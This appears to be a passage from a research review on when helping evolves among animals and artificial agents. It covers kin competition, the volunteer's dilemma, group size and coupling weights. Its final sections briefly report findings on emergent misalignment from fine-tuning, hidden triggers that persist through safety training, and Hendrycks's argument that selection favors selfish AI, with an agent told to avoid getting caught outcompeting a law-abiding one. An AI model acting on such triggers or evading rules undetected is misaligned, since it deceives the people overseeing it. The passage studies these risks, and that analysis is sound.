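The pattern could differ if cooperation provides the scarce resource. Brockhurst and colleagues expect bacteria with plenty of oxygen to build fewer films, because they wouldn't need them. Scarcity of iron raises B by making siderophores more valuable, but it also raises C because cells produce more of them. According to *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities*, selection therefore favors cheating strongly just when siderophores bring large benefits. Whether cooperation gains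 depends on whether B or C rises faster.

### Why some models favor help in harsh conditions

The argument that hardship promotes cooperation is old. Peter Kropotkin made resource availability central to the evolution of cooperation in his book *Mutual Aid*, which Rodrigues (2018) cites in *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* as the origin of the idea. In some recent models, hard conditions can also favor helping.

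Much of the disagreement comes from Taylor's assumption that each patch has a fixed number of places, all of them full. Platt and Bever argue that this assumption fits only some species, and that kin competition is weaker where places are empty or cooperative groups can grow.

If 15 youngsters compete for ten places in a patch, one that survives through a neighbor's help takes a place from another. If a hard winter has left only six alive, a rescued youngster fills a place that would otherwise stay empty. Conditions are hard in both cases, but *a* is high in the first and close to zero in the second. Help can also create places. Platt and Bever's examples include beaver dams and a plant pathogen, *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, that causes its host to make food that only cells carrying certain genes can digest.

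Kanwal and Gardner found another way around the cancellation. In their model, the young can leave a crowded patch more readily than an uncrowded one, and selection favors those that do. The extra survivors produced by helping then move away instead of displacing kin, which brings a down to zero. Some of those that leave die on the way. With five breeders to a patch, Kanwal and Gardner's formulas give these limits on the cost of helping, as a fraction of the benefit:

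| Share of dispersers that die | Young leave more readily when crowded | Young leave at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Selection favors more altruism when leaving is more dangerous, because fewer of the young leave and neighbors are more closely related. If the young leave at a fixed rate regardless of crowding, Taylor's cancellation applies again and the danger makes no difference. Kanwal and Gardner confirmed the general pattern in simulations of 50,000 breeders.

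In *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013) keep the population size fixed. They point out that competition also hurts selfish individuals, and that altruism can evolve with almost no assortment where selfish individuals compete with one another.

An invented example shows how this could work. A helper loses 1 and its partner gains 3, while two selfish individuals that meet each lose 2 in a fight over food. With random matching, everyone in a selfish population loses 2 but a rare helper loses only 1, so helpers spread. Once helpers are common, they gain 2 each, but a selfish individual among them gains 3, so helpers don't take over completely. The population settles at half helpers and half selfish individuals.

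Whether this is altruism depends on what we compare helping with. A rare helper in the example loses 1 by helping but would have lost 2 by being selfish, so it gains 1 under the counterfactual definition of cost. Scarcity here favors avoiding a destructive fight, which an individual with no concern for its partner would also have reason to do.

How long a shortage lasts can also matter. Rodrigues modeled groups in rich and poor patches that could change from one generation to the next. Members of rich groups became more equal in their reproduction when the differences between patches persisted, and tended to become less equal when the differences fluctuated. The amount of food at one moment is therefore not enough to predict how selection will shape social behavior.

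In a population of artificial agents, the designer decides how local the competition is. Suppose a simulation always contains 100 agents in ten groups, and a copy of a successful agent replaces each one that dies. If the copy is always of the most successful agent in the same group, competition is local, and a group gains nothing by sharing well. If the copy is of one of the most successful agents in the whole population, groups that share well can spread, even though the food supply and coupling strengths could be identical in both simulations.

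### Does scarcity narrow help to closer relatives?

The results so far concern how much agents help. Rosseau and colleagues, whose agents weight each other's payoffs by genetic similarity, predict that scarcity also changes whom agents help. When resources are plentiful, they expect any two agents that share at least one gene to cooperate. As the population approaches the largest size its environment can support, they expect agents to favor closer relatives, because food given to a distant relative is no longer available for a closer one.

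In their example, agents of type A share 60 percent of their genes with type B and 60 percent with type C, while B and C share only 20 percent. Scarcity might make cooperation worthwhile only between types that share more than 50 percent of their genes. B and C would then be enemies, and A would be on good terms with both. A might mediate between them, or side with one to eliminate the other, because it would rather lose one related type than see both destroyed.

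Rosseau and colleagues have not tested whether helping survives when resources are scarce. They propose to do so in Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents gather food and water, fight and reproduce. In their completed experiments, the payoffs are fixed and nothing runs out.

The prediction doesn't require the agents' weights to change. An agent with food for everyone can help each recipient that is similar enough to justify helping. If it has only one piece left, it has to compare the recipients, and if two are equally hungry, it feeds the closer relative.

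Unequal hunger could reverse that order. With a squared drive and small pieces of food, the value of feeding a recipient is roughly proportional to its similarity times its deficit. A recipient with a similarity of 0.6 and a deficit of 0.2 scores 0.12, while one with a similarity of 0.2 and a deficit of 0.8 scores 0.16, so the agent would feed the more distant relative. A homeostatic agent may therefore narrow its help less than Rosseau and colleagues expect, especially if the famine leaves distant relatives hungriest.

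Selection could further narrow which agents receive help. In the earlier population with one agent of every genotype, relatedness was zero at a similarity of 0.5, which is also the cutoff in this example. Selection in that population would not favor help that lowers the helper's fitness when the recipient's similarity is 0.5 or less, however plentiful the food.

Some evidence from animals suggests that food affects how widely they help. Brockhurst and colleagues cite a 2006 study, *Limited food induces nepotism in drywood termites*, and report that termites cooperated most in colonies with abundant food. This fits the prediction, but termites differ too much from Rosseau and colleagues' agents for the finding to count as a test of it. A direct test would vary the food supply while keeping the agents' genotypes and weights fixed, and record how similar the recipients of help are at each level.

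## Does helping survive in larger groups and populations?

Most of the examples so far involve two agents. Adding agents can mean coupling each one to more partners, putting more of them on the same task, or enlarging the population in which they compete. For example, a warehouse might have a thousand robots that work in teams of five, with each robot coupled only to the one it hands boxes to. Changing the number of partners changes an agent's own priorities, and changing the group size changes how much of the task it can leave to others. Population size matters only if the agents reproduce or a designer copies some of them.

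### Adding up partners or averaging them

A designer who couples an agent to N partners can give each partner's drive the full weight w:

D = D_self + w × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)

The agent's own drive then has only 1/(1 + wN) of the total weight. At w = 0.5, that is two thirds with one partner, one sixth with ten and about 2 percent with 100. But adding partners doesn't make the agent more willing to feed any one of them. It still loses C and gains wB by feeding a partner, so the helping threshold stays at C/B for any N.

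The shrinking share matters when one act helps every partner at once, since the agent then gains wNB. Suppose an agent at −0.5 could give each partner a snack that lowers the partner's drive by 0.03, but only by running its own energy down to −1, where Yoshida and Man's agents die. The agent's drive would rise from 0.25 to 1, so C is 0.75. At w = 0.5, the agent would do this once it had more than 50 partners.

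The designer could instead divide w among the N partners, giving each one's drive a weight of w/N. The agent's own share stays at 1/(1 + w), so it no longer starves itself for 51 snacks. But helping a single partner now brings only wB/N, so the agent stops helping when N exceeds wB/C. For a fed Possessor that looks one step ahead, B is ten times C when the partner is hungry. At w = 0.5 the limit is therefore five partners, and with more than that it would eat the food itself. A Possessor with foresight would reach its limit at about 45 partners.

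| | Full weight for each partner | Weight divided among partners |
|---|---|---|
| Own drive's share of the total weight | 1/(1 + wN) | 1/(1 + w) |
| Agent helps one partner if | wB > C | wB > NC |
| Agent helps all partners at once if | wNB > C | wB > C |

### How much do learning agents have to share?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculated how much reward players must share before cooperation is always their best choice. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma for n players, a player that cooperates gives up d, and the other players gain c between them. Each player keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The largest share it can keep, which they call the self-interest level, is

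s = c / (c + d(n − 1))

With c = 3 and d = 1, players can keep at most 75 percent in a pair, 25 percent in a group of ten and 3 percent in a group of 100. The weight a player gives to each other player, relative to itself, is (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). At the limit this equals d/c, or one third, for every n, which is the same as the helping threshold C/B. Players in larger groups can keep less because they must give this weight to more partners, such as all 99 others in a group of 100.

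Players can keep more of their rewards if each player's choice affects only some of the others. When players stand in a ring and cooperation helps only one neighbor, each can keep 75 percent however long the ring is, provided it shares only with the player whose choice affects it. Willis and colleagues also tried a ring in which every player affects every other, with the effect halving at each step of distance. As that ring grows, the share players can keep falls toward 43 percent but no lower, and they need to share only with their two nearest neighbors. This suggests a third design for coupling, in which an agent gives full weight to the few partners it can help most and none to the rest.

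Learning agents may fail for other reasons. In the Commons Harvest experiments, Willis and colleagues first trained agents without sharing and added them one at a time. Groups of two to four left enough apples on the trees in all five runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate everything, and nothing grew back. An agent that picks an apple gets all of it but bears only part of the later loss, and that part shrinks as more agents join. The researchers scaled apple growth to the number of agents in Clean Up but not in Commons Harvest, so larger groups in Commons Harvest also had less food per agent. Scarcity may have contributed as much to the collapse as group size. The researchers measured the self-interest level only for the full groups of seven.

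Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents in Clean Up at several group sizes. In one condition, each agent's reward included a weight times the average outcome of the others, which is the divided design. The weight that gave the largest total harvest in tuning was 0.01 for three agents and 0.03 for seven. These weights are small because they multiply a running total of past rewards. Dividing each by the number of partners gives 0.005 in both cases, as the calculation predicts for a weight divided among more partners. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the researchers chose from a limited set of weights and sought the best one, not the smallest that works.

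Those agents did keep the river clean in the larger group, but they divided the harvest very unequally:

| Group size | Apples in total | Apples per agent, from most to least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 585, 425, 0 |
| 7 | 2,609 | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 |

In a group of five, the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning. Sharing had also turned one of Willis and colleagues' agents into a full-time cleaner, but that agent received part of what the others earned, whereas coupling transfers nothing between agents. An agent that cleans because its partners' meals lower its coupled drive can still starve. If the number of copies an agent left depended on how many apples it ate, the cleaners would leave none.

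### Many possible helpers and one in need

A hungry agent may have several coupled partners, any of which could feed it. If one delivery is enough, each partner would prefer that another make it. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies it to people who pass an injured person while evacuating a building.

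Suppose that N identical agents decide at the same moment, without communicating, and that wB is greater than C, so that any of them would help if it were alone. No agent can count on another to help, but if all of them were certain to help, each would do better to leave it to the rest. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, each therefore helps with some probability. Let q be the chance that an agent doesn't help. An agent that helps gains wB − C for certain. One that doesn't help gains wB if at least one of the other N − 1 does, which happens with probability 1 − q^(N−1). Agents randomize only if the two options are equally good, so q^(N−1) must equal C/(wB). The chance that nobody helps is q^N, or

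(C/wB)^(N/(N−1))

For a fed agent with a hungry partner in the food-sharing task, C/B is 0.1. At w = 0.5, C/(wB) is then 0.2:

| Possible helpers | Chance that a given agent helps | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 20% |

The hungry agent is worse off with ten coupled partners than with one. Help is even less reliable when C is larger relative to B. With the C of 0.03 and B of 0.09 from the first food-passing example, the hungry agent gets no help 44 percent of the time when there are two possible helpers and 64 percent when there are ten. Stronger coupling can make up for a larger group. In the food-sharing case, ten agents need a w of about 1.8 to be as reliable as two agents with a w of 0.5.

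*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments with people tend to confirm the prediction that each person is less likely to help in a larger group, but usually not the prediction that the chance of anyone helping falls. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade found that people helped immediately when they were alone, and later and less often in a group. Yet those in need received help sooner and more often in larger groups. Campos-Mercade explains this with a model that has both altruistic and selfish bystanders.

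A small change to the calculation shows how such a mixture could work. Suppose that each possible helper has a 30 percent chance of being coupled and a 70 percent chance of being selfish, and that nobody knows which of the others are coupled. In a small group, a coupled agent always helps because it can't rely on anyone else. The chance that nobody helps is 70 percent with one possible helper, 49 percent with two and 17 percent with five, and it is lowest, at 14 percent, with six. Beyond that, coupled agents begin to leave the task to one another, and the chance rises toward 20 percent.

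With six or more possible helpers, these percentages are the same as when every agent is coupled. Coupling more agents would not help the hungry one, because each coupled agent would then help less often. Evidence that individuals help less when others are present therefore doesn't show that the victim is worse off. This applies to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), in which simulated people responded to an emergency more slowly and less often when more bystanders were present.

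The volunteer's dilemma also has equilibria in which exactly one agent helps. Identical agents have trouble reaching one of these without communicating, as *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* explains. But homeostatic agents are seldom identical for long. With a squared drive, the best-fed agent has the lowest C, so if the agents can see one another's energy, they could learn to leave the delivery to whichever has eaten most recently. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* reports that groups whose members differ have a similar advantage in punishing people who break a norm.

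Agents can also learn to coordinate through practice, without communicating. Mohamed and colleagues used a game called Escape Room, in which at least half the agents must pull a lever at the same moment to let those waiting at the door escape. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each that escapes gains 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull. In groups of five whose rewards included the others' average outcome, three agents pulled and two escaped, for the highest possible total of 17 points, but the same three lost a point in every round. When inequity-averse agents had a running record of who had been ahead, they took turns and all gained overall, but the total fell to about 13 because they sometimes failed to coordinate.

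In Escape Room, too, dividing the weight among more partners should do no harm. When one more pull is enough to open the door, that pull gives the other agents an average of 5 to 5.6 points at every group size that Mohamed and colleagues tried between three and twelve, so a weight of about 0.2 on that average is enough to justify losing a point. In one design, however, the agents kept their ordinary reward and used the others' average outcome only to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. They reached 69 percent of the highest total with ten agents and nothing with twelve, even though the researchers tuned the weight separately for each group size.

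Mohamed and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution, since the part of the average that responds to any one agent's action shrinks as 1/(N − 1). The decline was not steady, however, because these agents also reached only 69 percent in groups of three but 93 percent in groups of five. Inequity-averse agents lose reward for being ahead of or behind the others. Those that estimated the others' outcomes with a model of their own reward reached the highest total at every group size from three to twelve. Those that received the others' actual rewards did worse as groups grew, reaching only 3.8 of a possible 45 points with ten agents. How agents judge their partners' outcomes and use them in learning can therefore matter as much as the number of partners.

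### What weight does selection favor in larger groups?

The earlier results on inherited weights were for pairs. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, extend them to groups of n agents drawn at random from a very large population. Each agent chooses how much effort, e, to put into a common good. The amount of the good is

G = [(e₁^(1−σ) + … + eₙ^(1−σ)) / n]^(1/(1−σ))

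When σ is zero, G is the plain average of the efforts, so one agent's effort can replace another's. As σ rises, the smallest effort counts for more. Each agent's payoff is G^α minus e^β/β, where e is the agent's own effort, α is below 1, so each further unit of the good is worth less, and β is at least 1. Agents know one another's weights, and each chooses its best response to the others' efforts. Agents with higher payoffs then pass on their weights to more of the next generation.

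Selection pushes the weight on each groupmate's payoff toward

w = (α + σ − 1) / (n(β − α) + α + σ − 1)

The sign depends on α + σ − 1 alone. It is positive when efforts are complements and negative when they are substitutes, as in pairs. Group size affects only the denominator, so a larger group brings the weight closer to zero from either side. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and σ = 0.7, efforts are complements. The table also gives effort as a percentage of the level that would be best for the whole group, calculated from Cheikbossian and Peña's equations:

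| Group size (n) | Weight on each groupmate | Sum of the weights | Effort at that weight | Effort if all are selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.17 | 34% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.27 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.35 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.019% | 0.010% |

As groups grow, the stable weight on each groupmate falls. Cheikbossian and Peña describe this as evolution toward selfishness and attribute it to one agent's weight having less effect on the others in a large group. But the number of groupmates grows faster than the weight on each one falls, so the total weight rises toward 0.4. In a group of 100, agents at the stable weight work almost twice as hard as selfish ones.

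This extra effort makes little practical difference. When one agent changes its effort, the group average changes by only 1/n as much, and a selfish agent counts only its own gain from that. To reach the best level for the group, agents would need to put a weight of 1 on every groupmate, whatever the group's size, but selection moves them further from this as the group grows. In this model, coupling persists in large groups but helping almost disappears.

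The formula assumes that the population settles on one weight, which doesn't always happen. Selection can bring a population to a weight at which agents with slightly more or slightly less concern for others both do better than the rest. The population then splits into coexisting types, which biologists call evolutionary branching. In Cheikbossian and Peña's model, this happens when one agent's effort can easily replace another's and the cost of effort doesn't rise too steeply. If one agent does less, its groupmates make up most of the difference, so no single level of concern is best for everyone.

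They checked these results by simulating 5,000 individuals over 20,000 generations, with α = 0.5 and β = 1. The population started near w = 0, and each newborn had a 1 percent chance of a small change in its weight:

| σ | Group size | Predicted weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.17 | One type, with concern for others |
| 0.3 | 2 | −0.25 | One type, spiteful |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.67 | Approaches the predicted weight, then splits |
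| 0.16 | 2 | −0.52 | Approaches the predicted weight, then splits |
| 0.16 | 4 | −0.20 | One type, spiteful |

With these settings, a population splits if σ is below 0.186 in pairs or below 0.141 in groups of four. At σ = 0.16, doubling the group size from two to four therefore prevents the split. In a larger group, a mutant's unusual weight changes its groupmates' efforts less, so it gains less by being different. Only populations predicted to settle on a negative weight can split. Cheikbossian and Peña can't say in general how long the coexisting types last.

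### Small populations and spite

Cheikbossian and Peña's population is very large. In a small one, random matching slightly favors harming others. Suppose that a population has M agents, x of which carry some trait. An agent can't be its own partner, so a carrier's partner is a carrier with probability (x − 1)/(M − 1), while a non-carrier's partner is a carrier with probability x/(M − 1). Assortment is the difference between the two:

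r = −1/(M − 1)

The value of r is −0.11 in a population of ten and −0.01 in a population of 100. Alger and Weibull note that when inherited actions evolve, selection makes individuals act as if they put a weight of r on the other's payoff. When r is negative, rB can exceed C only if B is also negative, which means harming the partner.

Suppose an agent in a population of ten gives up 1 copy to deprive its partner of 12. The other nine agents lose 12/9, or 1.33, on average. The spiteful agent has lost less than that, so its share of the next generation grows. An agent that helps its partner, by contrast, raises the average of the others and falls slightly behind, even if it gives up nothing.

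The effect is small unless the population is tiny, and it can be outweighed. In the earlier two-player game with complementary efforts, the stable weight was one third in a very large population. Putting the negative r into the formula for a stable weight gives about 0.32 in a population of 100 and 0.19 in a population of ten. Coupling survives in both populations because the benefit of the partner's response outweighs the disadvantage of helping a competitor.

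### When agents meet only their neighbors

Limited contact can protect helpers in a population of any but the smallest size. Picture the agents as points on a graph, each linked to k neighbors. A helper pays C for each neighbor, and each neighbor gains B. Now and then a random agent dies, and its neighbors compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves, with a slightly better chance for those with higher payoffs. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that selection favors helping in a large population of this kind if

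B/C > k

Helping can survive because copies settle next to their parents, so helpers tend to have helpers around them. When a helper and a selfish agent compete for the same empty place, the helper has on average one more helper among its other neighbors than the selfish agent does. It receives one extra B but loses C for each of its k neighbors, so with four neighbors, selection favors helping only if B is more than four times C. If partners don't respond to an agent's weight, selection favors a coupling strength of about 1/k, which is 0.25 with four neighbors and 0.1 with ten.

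In a finite population where every agent occupies an equivalent position, B/C must exceed (M − 2)/(M/k − 2). For four neighbors this gives:

| Population size (M) | B/C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 100 | 4.3 |
| Very large | 4 |

If M is no more than twice k, no benefit is large enough for helping to survive. When everyone is connected to everyone else, k is M − 1 and the expression becomes −(M − 1), which is the condition for spite in a small population with random matching. Having few contacts therefore protects helpers only if the population is much larger than the number of contacts.

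The rule also requires that a single interaction has only a small effect on reproduction, that costs and benefits are additive, and that all agents have the same number of neighbors. The order of events matters even more. If a program first picks an agent to copy, favoring those with high payoffs anywhere in the population, and then replaces a random neighbor with the copy, selection never favors helping, however large B is. The neighbors an agent helps become more likely to reproduce, and their copies may replace the helper. The rule B/C > k holds only when the program removes an agent first and then lets its neighbors compete to fill its place.

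## Does coupling survive retraining and selection among AI variants?

In those simulations, a fixed rule determines which agents are removed and which are copied. AI developers can also train an agent further, edit it or replace it with a different design. The effect of these interventions on coupling depends first on where the agent's coupling strength is stored.

### Where the coupling strength is stored

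Yoshida and Man wrote w into the reward function, so training could change the agent's neural network but not w, which stayed at 0.5. More training with the same reward should therefore maintain helping, or restore it after a disruption. But an agent uses its reward function only during training. Anyone who has the finished network can train it further with w set to zero, and the agent will then get more reward by keeping its food. Training a new agent from scratch would also take little compute, since the food-sharing agents needed only 25,000 steps.

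Sanyal's planner has no separate training phase. It calculates the coupled shortfall every time it chooses an action, so setting w to zero stopped the helping at once.

A designer could instead make w a parameter that training adjusts. The coupling would not last if training adjusted w to lower the agent's own coupled drive. With w = 0.5, the earlier agent at −0.2 with a partner at −0.5 has a coupled drive of 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.165. Passing a piece of food lowers that by 0.045. Setting w to zero lowers it by 0.125 but leaves the partner as hungry as before, and a negative w would lower it further. Training therefore has to adjust w using some score other than the coupled drive, and the coupling will last only if helping raises that score.

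Many AI systems have no such number. A language model trained on examples of considerate behavior may help others even when this makes it do worse at its own task, but that tendency is spread across billions of network weights. An observer can still estimate an implied w by finding the most task performance the model will give up to help, much as psychologists measure a person's welfare trade-off ratio. Once Yoshida and Man's trained network is separated from its reward function, its w also has to be estimated from its behavior.

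| Where w is stored | What further training can change | What a person editing the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the reward function | The learned behavior, but not w | Set w to zero and retrain |
| A parameter that training adjusts | w itself, in whichever direction raises the training score | Set w to zero, or freeze it |
| Implicit in the network's weights | The disposition, possibly as a side effect of training for something else | Train against it, with no number to check afterward |

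Freezing w prevents training from changing it, but whoever controls the code can unfreeze it, and whoever chooses which agents to run can replace a coupled agent with an uncoupled one.

### What later training does to a disposition

Experiments with language models show that training can change a disposition it does not target. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, cite two examples from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a narrow set of examples of insecure computer code, and the models became misaligned far beyond coding. Batu El and James Zou fine-tuned agents to compete for an audience's approval, and the agents' harmful behavior also increased.

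Other dispositions are hard to remove. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that ordinary safety measures don't remove hidden triggers, which are inputs that set off behavior a model otherwise doesn't show. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that they give no reference for this claim. He adds that AI companies retrain their models when they find deceptive behavior, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

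These observations are compatible if further training mostly changes the behavior that appears during training, along with anything that depends on the same parts of the network. Behavior behind a hidden trigger never appears during training, so training does not directly correct it.

For an implicit w, this suggests that the retraining tasks matter as much as the amount of retraining. If a hungry partner is present and only the agent's own performance counts, each act of help lowers the agent's score, and training should gradually remove the habit. If the tasks involve no partner, training doesn't directly affect helping, which might persist or might change as a side effect. This is an inference from language models, which have no energy level to regulate. One could test it by retraining a coupled Possessor with w set to zero, once with a Partner present and once without, and comparing how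 often each version passes food.

### How fast a selfish variant spreads

Suppose that somebody has produced one selfish variant and that people copy it slightly more often than its coupled rivals. If they copy it 10 percent more per round, the ratio of selfish to coupled agents grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. Going from 1 percent of the population to half means going from a ratio of 1:99 to 1:1, so the number of rounds is

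ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

| Extra copying per round | Rounds from 1% to half the population |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 7 |

These advantages are invented, and a round could last anywhere from minutes, for a program that rewrites agents' instructions, to months, for new versions of a model. The early rounds can be misleading because the selfish variant remains rare for so long. With a 10 percent advantage, it makes up only 9 percent of the population after 24 rounds, but reaches half after about 48.

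The direction can also be reversed by whoever does the copying. As a second illustration, suppose that a selector scores each agent by its own payoff plus v times its partner's payoff. Helping lowers the first part by C and raises the second by vB. If agents meet at random, coupling therefore gains ground when

vB > C

The selector's weight, v, plays the role of relatedness, r. If B is three times C, coupled agents spread under a selector with v = 0.5 and disappear under one with v = 0.2. When the costs of helping vary and partners do not respond to an agent's weight, w, selection pushes w toward v, just as natural selection pushes it toward r.

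Both can operate together. When relatedness is r, a helper's own payoff changes by −C + rB compared with a non-helper's, because its partner is also likelier to help. Its partner's payoff changes by B − rC for the same reason. Adding v times the second to the first gives the condition

C/B < (r + v) / (1 + rv)

This is the earlier formula for a stable weight, with v replacing the partner's response, ρ. When r = 1, the limit on C/B is 1 for any v, because an agent that meets only its own kind bears the costs and receives the benefits of the same trait.

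### Evolving the weight while agents learn

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let concern for others evolve while agents learned to play five-player versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Each agent's reward was its game earnings plus an internal reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from the recent earnings of all five players. This network served as an inherited w, although it could also express more complicated preferences, such as a dislike of inequality.

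Reinforcement learning shaped each agent's behavior to suit its total reward. On a slower timescale, the program copied agents that had earned more in the game and made small random changes to their reward networks. There were 50 agents in the population, and the researchers tried several ways of grouping and scoring them:

| Reward network | Who plays with whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Almost nothing in Clean Up; overpicking in Harvest |
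| None | Similarly cooperative agents | The same |
| One for each agent | Random | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | Similarly cooperative agents | Very high earnings in both |
| One for the whole group | Random | About as high |

The program ranked agents by recent cooperativeness in order to match similar ones. In Clean Up, it counted the steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it measured how far the agent's earnings had fallen below the group's average.

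With random matching and separate reward networks, both r and v were close to zero, and the reward networks tended to evolve toward selfishness. Matching cooperative agents with one another raised r, and concern for others then became advantageous.

The second row of the table shows why the location of w matters. Without reward networks, matching did not favor cooperative agents, even though the networks that controlled behavior were also inherited. This was probably because each agent kept learning from a reward that counted only its own earnings. Any cooperative habit it inherited would have lowered that reward, so learning would have removed the habit. When agents inherit a reward network, learning instead produces cooperation again in each new agent.

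In the last arrangement, the program gave all five players the same reward network and scored that network on the group's total earnings. That total was five times the average player's earnings, so scoring on average individual earnings would have ranked the networks in the same order. Wang and colleagues treat this arrangement as selection at the level of the group, but the sharing may have mattered more than the group score. Cooperation survived even though the networks that controlled behavior still competed on individual earnings.

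A single weight was not enough for both games. In Clean Up, the best reward networks mostly rewarded agents for other players' earnings. In Harvest, two parts of the network evolved large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think helped keep players from picking too many apples. Wang and colleagues also gave agents perfect information about one another's earnings, and matching agents by cooperativeness depends on an honest signal of how cooperative they are.

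In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, one of Wang's coauthors, applied selection to language models playing a game in which they could donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the better-performing half survived and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the changes came from how the models revised their strategies rather than from selection.

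Pilgrim and colleagues separated those two causes in a simpler market. Each run had 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, they were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit per token of output (a word or part of a word) and weren't penalized for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was rewritten from a profitable agent's. In a third condition, the program removed and copied agents at random.

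| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Without selection, the changes were not statistically significant and went in the opposite direction to those in the token market. Selection therefore explains the collapse in accuracy in the token market, even though that market did not reward wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right, so charging for tokens removed the working and the accuracy that came with it. Prompts in that market came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents didn't know the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not have adjusted to it themselves.

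Selection was fast because the starting agents were unprofitable. An agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the most successful lineage made up 93 percent of the population on average. To grow that much from one agent in 20, a lineage must be copied about 25 percent more per round than its rivals. Luck also contributed, since the leading lineage reached 32 percent even with no selection.

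Helping could disappear in the same way. An agent that uses tokens to find out what its partner needs costs more to run. If buyers choose the cheapest agent that finishes its own task, they will select against helping even if they don't want selfish agents. For v to be positive, selectors must both care about the partner's welfare and measure it. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this, because their agents interacted only by competing for survival.

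### Are copies of one model relatives?

Every agent in that market ran on the same model, yet the agents competed as separate lineages. Their shared weights don't make them relatives, just as the genes all humans share don't make all humans close kin. Relatedness depends on the part that varies and gets copied, which in this market was the system prompt. If agents with different prompts met at random, r would be zero even though they all ran on the same model.

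If the market instead contains several models, only some of which help, and companies mostly run teams of copies of a single model, r is high for the tendency to help, as in the earlier example of a hundred networks. Whether copies count as relatives therefore depends on which trait is spreading and which models work together.

High relatedness affects which models spread, but it doesn't make an agent learn to help its copies. In Yoshida and Man's open-field task, the uncoupled agents shared a network and learned from their pooled experience. They still left each other immobilized, although each had about 300 steps to bring food before its partner died.

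The agents shared weights, but the learning algorithm credited each action only with the later reward of the agent that took it, strengthening the action if that reward was higher than expected. In the first food-passing example, an agent that passes its food forgoes a 0.03 reduction in its own drive, and its partner's drive falls by 0.09. The algorithm counts the 0.03 against passing and credits the 0.09 to whatever the partner was doing when the food arrived. Both updates go into the shared network, but neither makes the network more likely to pass food.

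A designer can share the credit by rewarding each agent for the fall in both agents' drives. Passing then earns 0.06 more than not passing, and the agents are in effect coupled at w = 1. The designer could also select whole networks, using a program that makes random changes to the network and keeps whichever version leaves the two agents best off together. This would favor passing even though neither agent's reward included the other's drive, because the program would score the network as a whole rather than each agent separately.

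The same distinction applies to copies of a commercial model. If a company trains each copy on its own performance, the copies have no more incentive to help one another than unrelated models would. If it trains them on the team's result, they may learn to help one another, but they might equally help a different model on the same team.

### Who does the selecting?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish. He starts from biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy what succeeds.

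Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes outperform the first, and companies under pressure will copy it. Careful developers can't prevent this by building altruistic systems, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete theirs. In terms of the earlier illustration, he expects v to be low wherever companies and armies compete.

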